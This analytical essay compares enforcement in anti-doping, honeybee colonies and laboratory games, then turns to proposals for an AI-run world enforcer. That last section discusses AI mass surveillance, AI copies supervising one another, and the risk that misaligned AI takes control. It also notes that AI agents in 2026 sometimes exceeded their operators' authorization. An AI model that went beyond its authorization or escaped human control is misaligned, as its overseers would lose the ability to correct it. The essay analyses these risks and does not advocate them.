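WADA's budget for 2027 is $56.3 million (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). Divided among 1,500 violations, that is about $37,500 each, but national agencies and sports federations pay for most of the testing. If we assume each sample costs $500 to $1,000 to collect and analyse, testing brings the total to roughly $130,000 to $220,000 per violation. This estimate leaves out athletes' time, legal costs and what dopers spend on concealment. It also counts catching dopers as the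 only benefit of testing, when the main purpose is to deter others.

The methods have changed as they would in an arms race, but there is no sign that either side is winning. Some athletes also still use old methods such as EPO, which laboratories have been able to detect since 2000. Carveth reports that the world marathon champion, Peres Jepchirchir, received a three-year ban in November 2026 after admitting that she had used the drug, and that the Ethiopian runner Mosisa Siyoum received an eight-year ban in October after testing positive for it.

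The passport probably did reduce the amount that athletes take. Extreme blood values became rarer among professional cyclists after it arrived, and smaller doses presumably do less harm. Nobody knows whether fewer athletes dope, because finding out would require comparable surveys over many years. *Hidden figures* points out that anti-doping programmes are hard to evaluate without such surveys, which are inexpensive compared with tests. The evidence therefore fits a fairly stable number of dopers taking smaller doses better than it fits runaway escalation, though it can't rule out a slow rise or fall in that number.

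Keeping up with doping has become more expensive. WADA's budget was $36 million in 2020, according to Associated Press' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026), and has since grown by more than half, well ahead of inflation. Some of the latest increase will pay for intelligence and investigations, the kind of work that exposed Armstrong and the Russian laboratory.

### Policing one's own champions

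The Olympic movement and the world's governments founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999 and share its core costs equally. Both want clean sport, but they also want popular events and medals. National anti-doping agencies do most of the daily work, and many of them depend on governments that would be embarrassed if their star athletes tested positive.

A national agency can protect its athletes by not testing them. Jamaica's agency carried out only one out-of-competition test in about the five months before the 2012 Olympics, according to its former head, Renee Anne Shirley. But an American agency brought down Armstrong, the country's most famous cyclist. National loyalty does not always prevent enforcement, especially where an agency has some independence from the people who run the sport.

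In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug. Chinese authorities concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food and did not suspend them. WADA did not appeal, so the swimmers could compete at the Tokyo Olympics. The public learned of the tests only in 2024. Traces of the drug in athletes who had stayed at the same hotel are consistent with contamination, but nobody has explained how the drug got into the hotel kitchen. An independent investigation cleared WADA's conduct, as Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* reports, though WADA had appointed the investigator.

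The United States has not paid its dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) since 2023 and by March 2026 owed $11.4 million. A law signed in February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside experts have audited the agency. WADA replies that an accounting firm already audits its finances every year, and that there would be chaos if every government attached conditions to its payments. The law calls for a check on whether WADA's governing bodies are doing their duty, which an ordinary financial audit does not establish. WADA's second argument is stronger, because a government that can withhold money until it approves of an enforcer's conduct could also use that power to protect its own athletes.

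The American dues are less than 7 percent of WADA's budget, and in February its president, Witold Bańka, called the agency financially very stable. By November its risk committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk, and WADA had already cut some research funding. Russia has not paid either, which WADA attributes to international sanctions. WADA's income forecast for 2026 to 2028 nevertheless included Russia's contributions but not America's, according to Sportal.bg's *Световната антидопингова агенция не е получила вноските от Русия и САЩ*.

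Withholding dues has also reduced the United States' influence, because countries in arrears cannot sit on WADA's main governing bodies. It lost its seat on the executive committee in January 2025, along with its vote on the reforms it wants. American athletes still compete under WADA's rules, and Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics.

### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, which took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, offered athletes a competition without most of these rules. The entrepreneurs Aron D'Souza and Maximilian Martin founded the event in 2023, and its backers include the investor Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr. The event still limited athletes to substances approved by the American drug regulator, so an athlete with access to an unapproved drug might gain an edge by taking it secretly, and the organisers would need testers to prevent this.

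*Enhanced Games enden mit nur einem neuen Weltrekord* (Oetiker, 2026) reports that 42 athletes competed in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting at the Enhanced Games. The organisers said that 38 of them had taken performance-enhancing substances under medical supervision, but did not publish the doses. Twelve swimmers and weightlifters achieved personal bests. Only Kristian Gkolomeev, a Greek swimmer, beat a world record, swimming the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds against the official record of 20.88. He won a $1 million bonus. The event also allowed high-tech swimsuits that are banned elsewhere, so drugs may not explain his time.

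The sprinter Fred Kerley had predicted that Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds would fall. He won in 9.97, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final (Outlook India, *Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026). Tristan Evelyn won the women's 100 metres in a time that would not have got her through the heats at the previous year's world championships (Mata, *Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026). Kerley and Evelyn both said they had taken no drugs.

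These results show little about how much drugs help, because the fields were small and few of the athletes were at the top of their sport. They also do not support D'Souza's claim that 99 percent of athletes dope anyway, because weak results would be expected if most of the best athletes stayed away, whether or not those athletes were clean.

Few of the best athletes moved to the Enhanced Games, even though first place paid $250,000, compared with $70,000 for a world title in athletics. Kerley was already suspended for missing drug tests when he signed up, and some of the swimmers had come out of retirement. Ben Proud, a British swimmer who won Olympic silver in 2024, was one of the more notable recruits. Athletes who joined risked their place in ordinary competition, since swimming's world federation had adopted a rule in 2025 that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in events that embrace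 doping. Cowen expected a network of protection agencies to shut out its rivals in a similar way. The low turnout is weak evidence that athletes prefer clean sport, because the established federations gave them such a strong reason not to leave.

Cadena 3's *Los Juegos Mejorados* (2026) reports that Enhanced Group, the company behind the event, lost almost $62 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than WADA's annual budget. Its revenue was $17.7 million, most of it from sponsorship of the games. The organisers invited the audience of about 2,500 and sold no tickets to the public. In September Enhanced Group (2026) announced a plan to merge every ten of its shares into one, which companies usually do when their share price has fallen very low.

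The company had said it would hold the games every year, but it has since launched a cheaper online series. Its main business is selling testosterone and other treatments to the public, so it may keep staging competitions at a loss as long as they bring in customers.

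## Policing in honeybee colonies and in laboratory groups

Honeybees enforce a limit on competition much more thoroughly than sports do, where drug tests miss most of the athletes who dope. When a worker bee lays an egg, other workers nearly always find and eat it within a day, though nobody pays or supervises them. Groups of people in laboratory games have also policed themselves without officials, at least for thirty rounds.

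### Why workers eat each other's eggs

A honeybee colony has one queen and thousands of workers, who are her daughters. Workers can't mate, but they have working ovaries. In bees, ants and wasps, an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a worker can still have sons.

Natural selection favours worker behaviour that leaves more copies of the worker's genes. A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he carries a copy of any given gene of hers. Her relatedness to her own son is 0.5. Her relatedness to a brother is 0.25, because half of her genes came from the queen, who passes each of them to half of her sons.

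For a nephew it depends on his mother. A male bee has only one set of genes and gives all of it to every daughter, so two workers with the same father share 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of their genes. Workers with different fathers share 0.25. A nephew receives half of his mother's genes, so the figure is 0.375 for a full sister's son and 0.125 for a half-sister's. If the queen has n mates who father equal numbers of workers, the average is 0.125 + 0.25/n:

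| Queen's mates | Own son | Brother | Average nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1375 |

When a honeybee queen has mated with more than two males, a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but she is always most closely related to her own. Selection therefore favours workers that lay their own eggs and eat those of other workers, much as each runner would gain from doping while his rival stayed clean.

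Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so Ratnieks and Visscher expected strong policing when they tested the idea in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They put male eggs laid by queens and by workers into 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 661 of the 1,461 queen-laid eggs, according to the counts in Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006). Much of the loss of queen-laid eggs probably came from moving them rather than from mistaken policing. When experimenters left queens' eggs in place, workers removed fewer than one in ten by mistake over two days, and the queens replaced most of those.

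Relatedness may not fully explain policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists had neglected the harm to the colony when workers reproduce. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* police eggs only once their colony is large, though their relatedness stays the same as it grows. Neither explanation easily accounts for this, since worker reproduction would harm a young colony most. However, workers in young colonies seem not to reproduce, so there may be nothing to police.

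### Policing and restraint in ten species

Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured how effective policing was by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's egg. Five of the species cover the range:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen lost |
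|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94 across the ten species. Laying was most common where workers were most closely related, the reverse of what would be expected if they gave up reproduction to help their relatives. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, laying was less common when workers were more closely related. Kinship therefore seems to produce some restraint, but policing has a much larger effect.

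Ten species are a small sample, though the result held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for common ancestry. The figures for queenless colonies also show that honeybee workers can lay. A bee needn't weigh the risk, as Becker's offenders do. Where other workers destroy nearly all workers' eggs, those that lay gain little, and laying becomes rare over many generations. Policing then takes little effort, because there are few eggs to find.

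### When policing spreads

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, studied the general problem of how groups suppress competition among their members. In his model, a member competes for a share of the group's resources with intensity z, and the group produces less as the average intensity Z rises. A member can also invest an amount a in policing, at a cost of c per unit. If the average investment is A, policing protects a fraction A of the resources from competition and divides it equally. A member's success is

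(A − c × a + (1 − A) × z/Z) × (1 − (1 − A) × Z).

The first bracket is the member's share and the second is the group's output. Let r be the relatedness within the group. Without policing, competition settles at 1 − r, so the group produces only r. Policing begins to spread if

c < 1 − r.

If c is 0.2, the model gives these results:

| Relatedness | Success without policing | Policing that evolves | Success with policing |
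|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing would use more resources than it saved. It spreads more readily when relatedness is low, as Frank (1996) emphasises. But it can't evolve when relatedness is exactly zero, because a member that polices then uses its own resources and gets no more protection than members that don't.

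Policing also replaces self-restraint in this model. As policing protects more of the resources, selection favours individuals that compete harder for the rest. If policing then stopped, the group would do worse than one that had never had it, at least until restraint evolved again.

Small differences in strength or resources among group members can lead to large differences in how much they police. The strongest members do most of the policing, so it is important to know whether they obey the rule themselves.

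### Eggs that escape the police

In rare honeybee colonies, which biologists call anarchistic, workers' eggs survive in large numbers. In the first one they studied, in Australia, most males were workers' sons, and nearly all of those workers had the same father. He had apparently passed on a trait that let his daughters' eggs escape removal. Such colonies have stayed rare, presumably because they raise fewer new workers and queens.

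Large nests may also give workers places to hide their eggs. In one colony of red honey ants, workers had produced 12 of the 18 males, although theory predicted policing or restraint because the queen had mated with several males. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant* suggests that the scattered rooms of the nest, which hold only a few workers each, may make policing difficult. But only two of the colonies in the study had produced any males.

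Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa evade policing in a more dangerous way. They can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females almost identical to their mothers. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape colonies north, among colonies of another subspecies, and descendants of a single Cape worker have spread through those colonies ever since. They enter a colony and lay eggs that its workers often fail to remove, and their daughters lay more eggs instead of gathering food. The host queen dies, the colony collapses, and the surviving parasites move to another. They resemble Olson's roving bandits because their line doesn't depend on any one colony surviving.

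### Enforcers who break the rule

In some species the workers that eat eggs also lay them, and some biologists think policing began as competition between laying workers. Similar behaviour occurs in people. According to Binghamton University, Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson became interested in it because a study found that the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish other cheats.

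Eldakar and Wilson (2008), in *Selfishness as second-order altruism*, modelled "selfish punishers", who cheat cooperators and punish other cheats. Suppose cheating is worth 10 more than cooperating when nobody punishes, and a share s of the group are selfish punishers. Each cheat loses 41 × s to punishment. Each punisher gains 1 × s, after costs, by driving rival cheats away from the people he exploits. A selfish punisher then does better than a cooperator by

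10 − 40s.

This advantage disappears when selfish punishers make up a quarter of the group. If they become more common than that, they do worse than cooperators and their share falls again. A cheat who never punishes does slightly worse than either, because he misses the gain from driving rivals away. But if punishers lost more by punishing than they gained, such cheats would outdo them and policing would collapse.

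Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, in *Power and Corruption* (2011), added a difference in power. In their model, enforcers who break the rule suffer less for it than other people do. Úbeda told Gizmodo that enforcers benefit from a lawful society and that being able to dodge the law compensates them for their work.

The argument reduces to two conditions. Let g be the gain from a breach, P the expected penalty for an ordinary member, p the expected penalty for an enforcer, and k the cost of enforcing. Ordinary members obey if P ≥ g, and enforcers keep working if g − p ≥ k. If g is 10 and k is 3, P must be at least 10 and p at most 7. Equal penalties cannot satisfy both conditions, so this kind of policing needs a privileged class. The group benefits only if the enforcers' own breaches do less harm than the ones they prevent. Larger privileges also attract more people into enforcement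 and leave fewer to obey.

However, a wage of 3 would cover the cost of enforcing, and the same penalty of 10 could then apply to everyone. The model therefore explains corruption better where enforcers are unpaid than in a modern police force.

In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's model in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (2012), a population that begins with nearly everyone cooperating ends up either with general cheating or with corrupt enforcers, meaning cheats who punish. It never goes directly to honest policing, but a corrupt population can get there if ordinary cooperators do even a little punishing themselves. By contrast, in a simulation in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, where individuals interact only with their neighbours, cheats who punish almost vanish early on, and cooperators who punish end up as the large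 majority.

### Choosing to live with punishment

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment that Gürerk published with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in 2006. They divided 84 people into groups of 12, which played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a community that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Each player then received 20 units of money and decided how many to put into their community's common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members.

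With all 12 players in one community, each unit a player contributed returned only 0.13 to him, so each player did best by keeping everything. But if everyone contributed everything, each player's 20 units would become 32. Each player then received another 20 units. In the community with sanctions, a player could spend 1 unit either to take 3 from another player or to give another player 1. Nobody received the 3 units taken, so each unit spent on punishment destroyed 4 in total.

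In the first round, only 37 percent of players chose the community with sanctions. They earned 38.1 units on average, compared with 44.4 in the community without sanctions, because of heavy punishment. But from the fifth round, people who contributed generously under sanctions earned more than those who contributed little in the other community. By the last round, 93 percent of players had chosen sanctions. Over the whole experiment, players contributed 91 percent of their money in the community with sanctions and 14 percent in the other.

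About 13 percent of all players began by contributing generously and punishing those who didn't. They paid for a benefit that everyone else in their community shared, so a purely selfish player would have contributed and left the punishing to them. Yet 63 percent of players punished somebody as soon as they moved in. Punishing cost less as cheating declined, and in the last ten rounds generous contributors who punished earned only 1.3 percent less than those who didn't.

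Further experiments in Gürerk's thesis tested punishments and rewards separately. A community that could only punish did about as well as one that could punish and reward, while contributions fell to low levels in a community that could only reward. Telling new players how earlier games had turned out made them more willing to join the punishing community and reduced the early losses.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all their criteria in five cities. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw those who chose them did not earn significantly more than the others. Unlike in the original experiment, players were not reluctant to choose sanctions at first, although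 those who did earned less in the first round in every city.

Results could be worse elsewhere, because some people punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found this to be widespread in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. In some societies, cooperators are about as likely as cheats to be punished, according to the review *Punishment*. One reason, according to *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, is that players can use a rule against cheats as an excuse to take resources from anyone ahead of them.

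### A punisher who takes bribes

In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues gave one player in each group the power to punish. The others could put money into a common fund, keep it, or offer some to this leader. For each player, the leader could take the bribe, punish the player, or do nothing.

The possibility of bribery reduced contributions to the fund by 25 percent. Giving the leader more power to punish usually raises contributions in such games, but here it lowered them, probably because players had more to gain by bribing the leader. People who had grown up in more corrupt countries were more likely to accept bribes.

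Muthukrishna and colleagues then tried making the leader's conduct visible and having him invest in the common fund. These measures helped in some conditions, but they reduced contributions further when the leader had little power and the fund offered poor returns. Seeing that a leader takes bribes may persuade players that bribing him is normal, and a weak leader can do little to change their minds.

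### From hives and games to agencies

Enforcement costs should also fall over time for agencies. In the laboratory, punishment was expensive until players expected it, and after that they rarely had to use it. But unlike policing in a beehive, an agency depends on a budget, and a legislature may see a low number of offences as a reason to cut it.

A worker bee that eats an egg helps her own genes, so she needs no wage and no supervisor, who would need supervising in turn. A human inspector lacks this motive because his relatedness to the people he protects is close to zero, which is the case where policing fails in Frank's model. Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, compared Switzerland's 26 cantons, using similarity among citizens in place of relatedness. Cantons with less similar citizens made more effort at policing, as the theory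 predicts. However, cities have more diverse populations and also need more police for other reasons, which could explain the correlation.

A worker bee can also identify an egg laid by another worker and destroy it at once. The Cape honeybee's success suggests how much policing depends on that ability. Anti-doping agencies need laboratory tests and hearings, and they have to work with much weaker evidence. Their mistakes can end an athlete's career, whereas a queen can replace an egg destroyed by mistake.

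The laboratory players could compare earnings in both communities and move every round at no cost, so their choices are better evidence than the low turnout at the Enhanced Games that people will accept policing voluntarily. But people who live under a militia or a gang can rarely leave so easily, so their enforcers have less reason to treat them well.

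## A single world enforcer run by AI

People who lived under a single world enforcer could not leave it, and no rival could replace it if it treated them badly. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that only such an enforcer could permanently limit some kinds of competition. None has existed, so most of the evidence for and against the idea is indirect.

### Selection one level up

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks what competition might do to people once they can copy and redesign their own minds. Suppose scientists learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. Some digital people would copy themselves as often as they could afford to, and would outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised programs. Others would hold on to humour, love and art for their own sake, but they would be less productive, so the first kind would gradually take over.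 In Bostrom's worst case, the economy keeps growing but nobody in it is conscious. He doesn't predict this outcome, but thinks nobody can confidently rule it out.

A government could tax the first way of life and subsidise the second. Bostrom prefers this to a ban, because people could still use the specialised programs where they were most valuable. But the policy would make the country less productive than a neighbour without it. Suppose two powers start with equal output, and the one that limits competition grows by 2 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. The slower-growing power's share of their combined output falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after a century, 5 percent after three centuries and less than 1 percent after five.

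Digital people who could copy themselves in days might go through the same change much faster. The restrained power might also foresee its decline and give up the policy before it had lost much. Bostrom concludes that if a local power suppresses selection among its own people, selection will "simply reemerge at a higher level", among the powers themselves. Only a world order without outside rivals would avoid this.

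In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

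Britain's ban on the slave trade partly supports Bostrom's argument. British sugar planters lost most of their share of the world market to rivals the ban did not bind. Yet Britain remained the leading naval power, because sugar was a small part of its economy and it had other advantages. A restrained power falls behind only if it loses more from restraint than its other advantages make up for. The argument is therefore strongest for limits that affect most of an economy, and much weaker for a rule against doping or a particular weapon.

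A shrinking share also doesn't mean defeat. Bostrom accepts that the restrained group might survive indefinitely, and even keep its numbers, while its rivals grew. He still considers this a disaster, because the rivals would take resources in space that people could have used for better lives. Someone who cares mainly about the people already alive could reasonably disagree.

Bostrom concedes at the end of his 2004 paper that under a singleton, an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. In his 2005 paper, he adds that extra layers of bureaucracy might waste more than coordination saves. He also lists ways that other states limit the damage when one state goes wrong. They may invade it or overtake it economically. Its people can emigrate, copy foreign technology or use a better-run country as a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggests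 that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have little reason to.

### Coordination and defence as alternatives

Assadi accepts much of Bostrom's reasoning but describes two other ways to stop competition from leading to a world almost nobody would have chosen. One is strong coordination among many powers. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves, and each had an obvious reason to notice somebody else fishing in his spot.

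States find this harder because they can't easily bind themselves. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over a territory. They could avoid the war by dividing the territory 60 to 40. But the first country would be stronger with its new land, and it might then demand the rest. One remedy is for each country to deposit money with a third party and forfeit it by breaking the agreement, much like the bond Becker and Stigler proposed for inspectors.

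More speculatively, the two countries could build robots together to enforce the treaty. Each country would then have to trust a machine that its adversary had helped design. Assadi mentions a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked legitimate but would accept fake warheads. The winning program accepted objects containing very little nuclear material.

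The other alternative is for defence to be much cheaper than attack, so that a community can ignore its rivals. The hunter-gatherers of the remote Andaman Islands were safe from farming societies until those societies had ships that could reach them, which suggests that such an advantage may be temporary. If an attacker must outspend a defender ten to one, the restrained power in the earlier example is safe for about 236 years, assuming both spend the same share of their output on arms. A ratio of a hundred to one only doubles that time. Lasting safety requires a defensive advantage that keeps growing, or an end to the difference in growth. Assadi mentions the expansion of the universe as one possible source of permanent safety, since in tens of billions of years it will have carried groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

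Assadi combines the three possibilities in a formula. The chance that competition determines the future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier solutions have failed, and all of them assume that humanity survives. Somebody who puts them at 70, 60 and 50 percent gets 21 percent. To get below 1 percent, he would have to be very confident in at least one of the solutions or fairly confident in all three. Three probabilities of 20 percent give 0.8 percent. The result is a lower bound because a world government might also collapse or fail to control competition. Assadi does not recommend particular numbers, and thinks that promoting coordination may be a better idea than promoting a world government.

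### The price of watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what would happen if somebody found an easy way to destroy a city with common materials. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. In a world of 7.7 billion people, that is more than 7,700, and governments would have to stop each of them beforehand.

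Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could be watched constantly for less than 1 percent of world output.

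The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of present costs. For 7.7 billion people it comes to $1.08 trillion a year, or about 1.2 percent of world output in 2019, which was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. Adjusting output for lower prices in poorer countries brings the share below 1 percent.

The budget also depends on how often the AI raises an alarm. It amounts to 1.6 cents for each hour of recording, which leaves almost nothing for human attention. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to deal with an alarm, costs $10 an hour including his equipment, and works 2,000 hours a year:

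| Alarms per person | Officers needed | Cost of officers per person each year |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3.9 million | $10 |
| One a week | 17 million | $43 |
| One a day | 117 million | $304 |

The officers take up a small part of the budget with monthly alarms, but with daily alarms the officers alone cost more than twice the $140 and make up about 3 percent of the world's workers.

Nearly all of these alarms would be false. Even monthly alarms would add up to 92 billion a year. If each of the 7,700 dangerous people set off one real alarm a year, an officer would have to work for about 500 years, on average, to come across one. Officers would probably stop paying attention, so the service would need planted alarms, like the planted breaches in Rahman's scheme, to check that they were still looking.

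AI could replace the officers too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider giving every person a separate AI watcher with human-level abilities. They estimate that renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person day and night would cost $87,600 a year, more than 600 times Bostrom's figure, and watching eight billion people would cost about seven times the world's annual output.

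Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest rate, the cost would reach $140 in about eleven years, and at the slowest in about thirty-six. They also expect advanced AI to make the world much richer, so surveillance would take a smaller share of its output. They doubt that the enforcer would need to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission.

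Bostrom thinks the system would probably save money at $140, because less crime would mean less spending on police, courts and prisons. A world without rival armies could save even more. Global military spending in 2019 was about $1.9 trillion, and a little over half of that would have paid for the tags. But the tags monitor individuals, while the main problem in Bostrom's argument for a singleton is rival states. A government could monitor all its citizens and still break a treaty, and Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse. A world enforcer would therefore also need the means to compel governments, which the $140 does not cover.

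The budget also leaves out the harm to innocent people. Bostrom expects that people who know they are being recorded would become more guarded and conventional. He also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 7,700 plotters, that would put 770,000 innocent people in prison. The paper does not judge whether the benefits of such a system would outweigh its dangers.

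### How an AI enforcer might keep its purpose

Human enforcers forget why a rule exists, grow old, take bribes and sometimes overthrow the people they work for. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could avoid all of these problems. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim such an institution is feasible, not that anybody will build it.

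The first step is to preserve the goal. With a written constitution, later judges have to guess what its writers would have thought about a new case. An AI system could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders, and the institution could store the resulting mind. When a new question arose centuries later, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

Stored data can become corrupted, but comparing several copies makes a wrong reading very unlikely. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1 percent chance of containing an error. If a computer accepts the majority version, three copies reduce the chance of a wrong reading to about 1 in 3,400, and five reduce it to about 1 in 100,000.

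Long calculations need protection too, since an early error can spoil everything after it. For a calculation of w steps, the total work with error correction grows in proportion to

w × log(w).

If a calculation grows from a million steps to a trillion, log(w) only doubles, so each step needs about twice as much hardware. Accuracy over a very long time is therefore practical. The institution could also keep copies in many places so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

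AI also removes the problem of succession. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the replacement of dead leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Ending aging may have less effect on how long rulers stay in power. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. AI systems need not age, and assassins could not kill one that had copies elsewhere.

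Finally, the institution would not depend on soldiers or officials who might refuse orders or stage a coup. Myerson's ruler had to treat his officials fairly because he needed their support, but a ruler with loyal machines would not have to. This could stop corrupt guards from ruining a good enforcer, but it would also remove one of the oldest limits on a bad one, which is that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

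Error correction can't prevent every kind of drift. It ensures that a computer stores and processes data correctly, but an AI system might process new information correctly and change its goals as a result. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting systems to an earlier, tested state. Systems that had to learn a lot would work under supervisors that had learned less and were therefore less likely to have changed. Several copies could also judge each important question separately and vote.

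Having copies of an AI supervise each other is an answer to the regress of guards, because a supervisor that has no goal except the institution's needs no premium to refuse a bribe. But this works only if the copies' errors are independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that all of them share a flaw from their original design, using a thousand copies does not reduce that chance. They might also fail to notice the flaw in each other.

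Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would pursue the intended goals and keep doing so, because they cannot exclude every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could stop changing. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no alien civilisation interferes.

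All of this assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, and that its builders have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the builders of a world enforcer would need to solve only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive tests. They expect that people could solve this version with enough time and effort, but they do not claim that this will happen before advanced AI is in wide use. If it doesn't, they think AI systems with the wrong goals would probably end up ruling the world.

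AI agents in 2026 still sometimes went beyond what their operators had authorized. The problem may be solvable, but nobody could yet safely give such agents the power to police the world.

### Would an enforcer without rivals decay?

In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson raises the opposite worry, that a world government might keep its power but become less capable. He points out that some systems improve with time while others decay. Life on Earth as a whole keeps adapting, but individual organisms age and die. Industries with many firms keep innovating, but older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate much less.

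This can happen without any change of purpose, as it does in large computer programs. Each new feature tends to make more parts of the program depend on one another, so the next change takes more work and is more likely to break something. Programmers can slow this down by reorganising the code, but they nearly always end up replacing the whole program. Legal systems also become more tangled. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result. If a world government's rules became unworkable, there would be no outside competitor ready to replace it.

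Hanson asks whether global governance resembles an open industry or an ageing firm, but does not claim to know. He also asks whether keeping such governance simple, with few connections between its parts, would be enough to prevent decay.

Regulators may already show a milder form of this problem. Companies find and copy better methods quickly, because those that fall behind lose customers. Governments adapt much more slowly, yet they have far more control over companies than companies are allowed to have over them. One explanation is that war selected for large states that could tax and draft their people without much interference, and that these states later used the same powers to regulate. On this view, giving the slower learner control over the faster one holds back both governments and companies.

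But to limit competition, a regulator has to steer companies somewhat more than they steer it. If companies had equal influence, they would capture the regulator and remove the rules that cost them money. The regulator needs to be able to learn from the industry without taking orders from it. Licensed private regulators for AI are one attempt at this, but a world enforcer would need a way to judge those regulators.

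History offers some evidence that states decay with age. In a later note, Hanson points to *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis, a method for studying deaths and mechanical failures, to hundreds of premodern states. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Differences in strength between states would by themselves make the risk fall with age, because the weaker states would disappear early, so something must have outweighed that effect. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity and rising inequality as possible causes.

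The study can't show what would happen to a world enforcer, because premodern states had neighbours. An old state may have fallen because it had decayed, because a younger state had improved, or both. Without neighbours, a decayed state might have gone on governing badly for centuries. Historians also have to decide when an ancient state began and ended, and a change of dynasty may count as an ending in one list but not in another. Finally, the states relied on human officials, whom Finnveden and colleagues propose to replace with AI.

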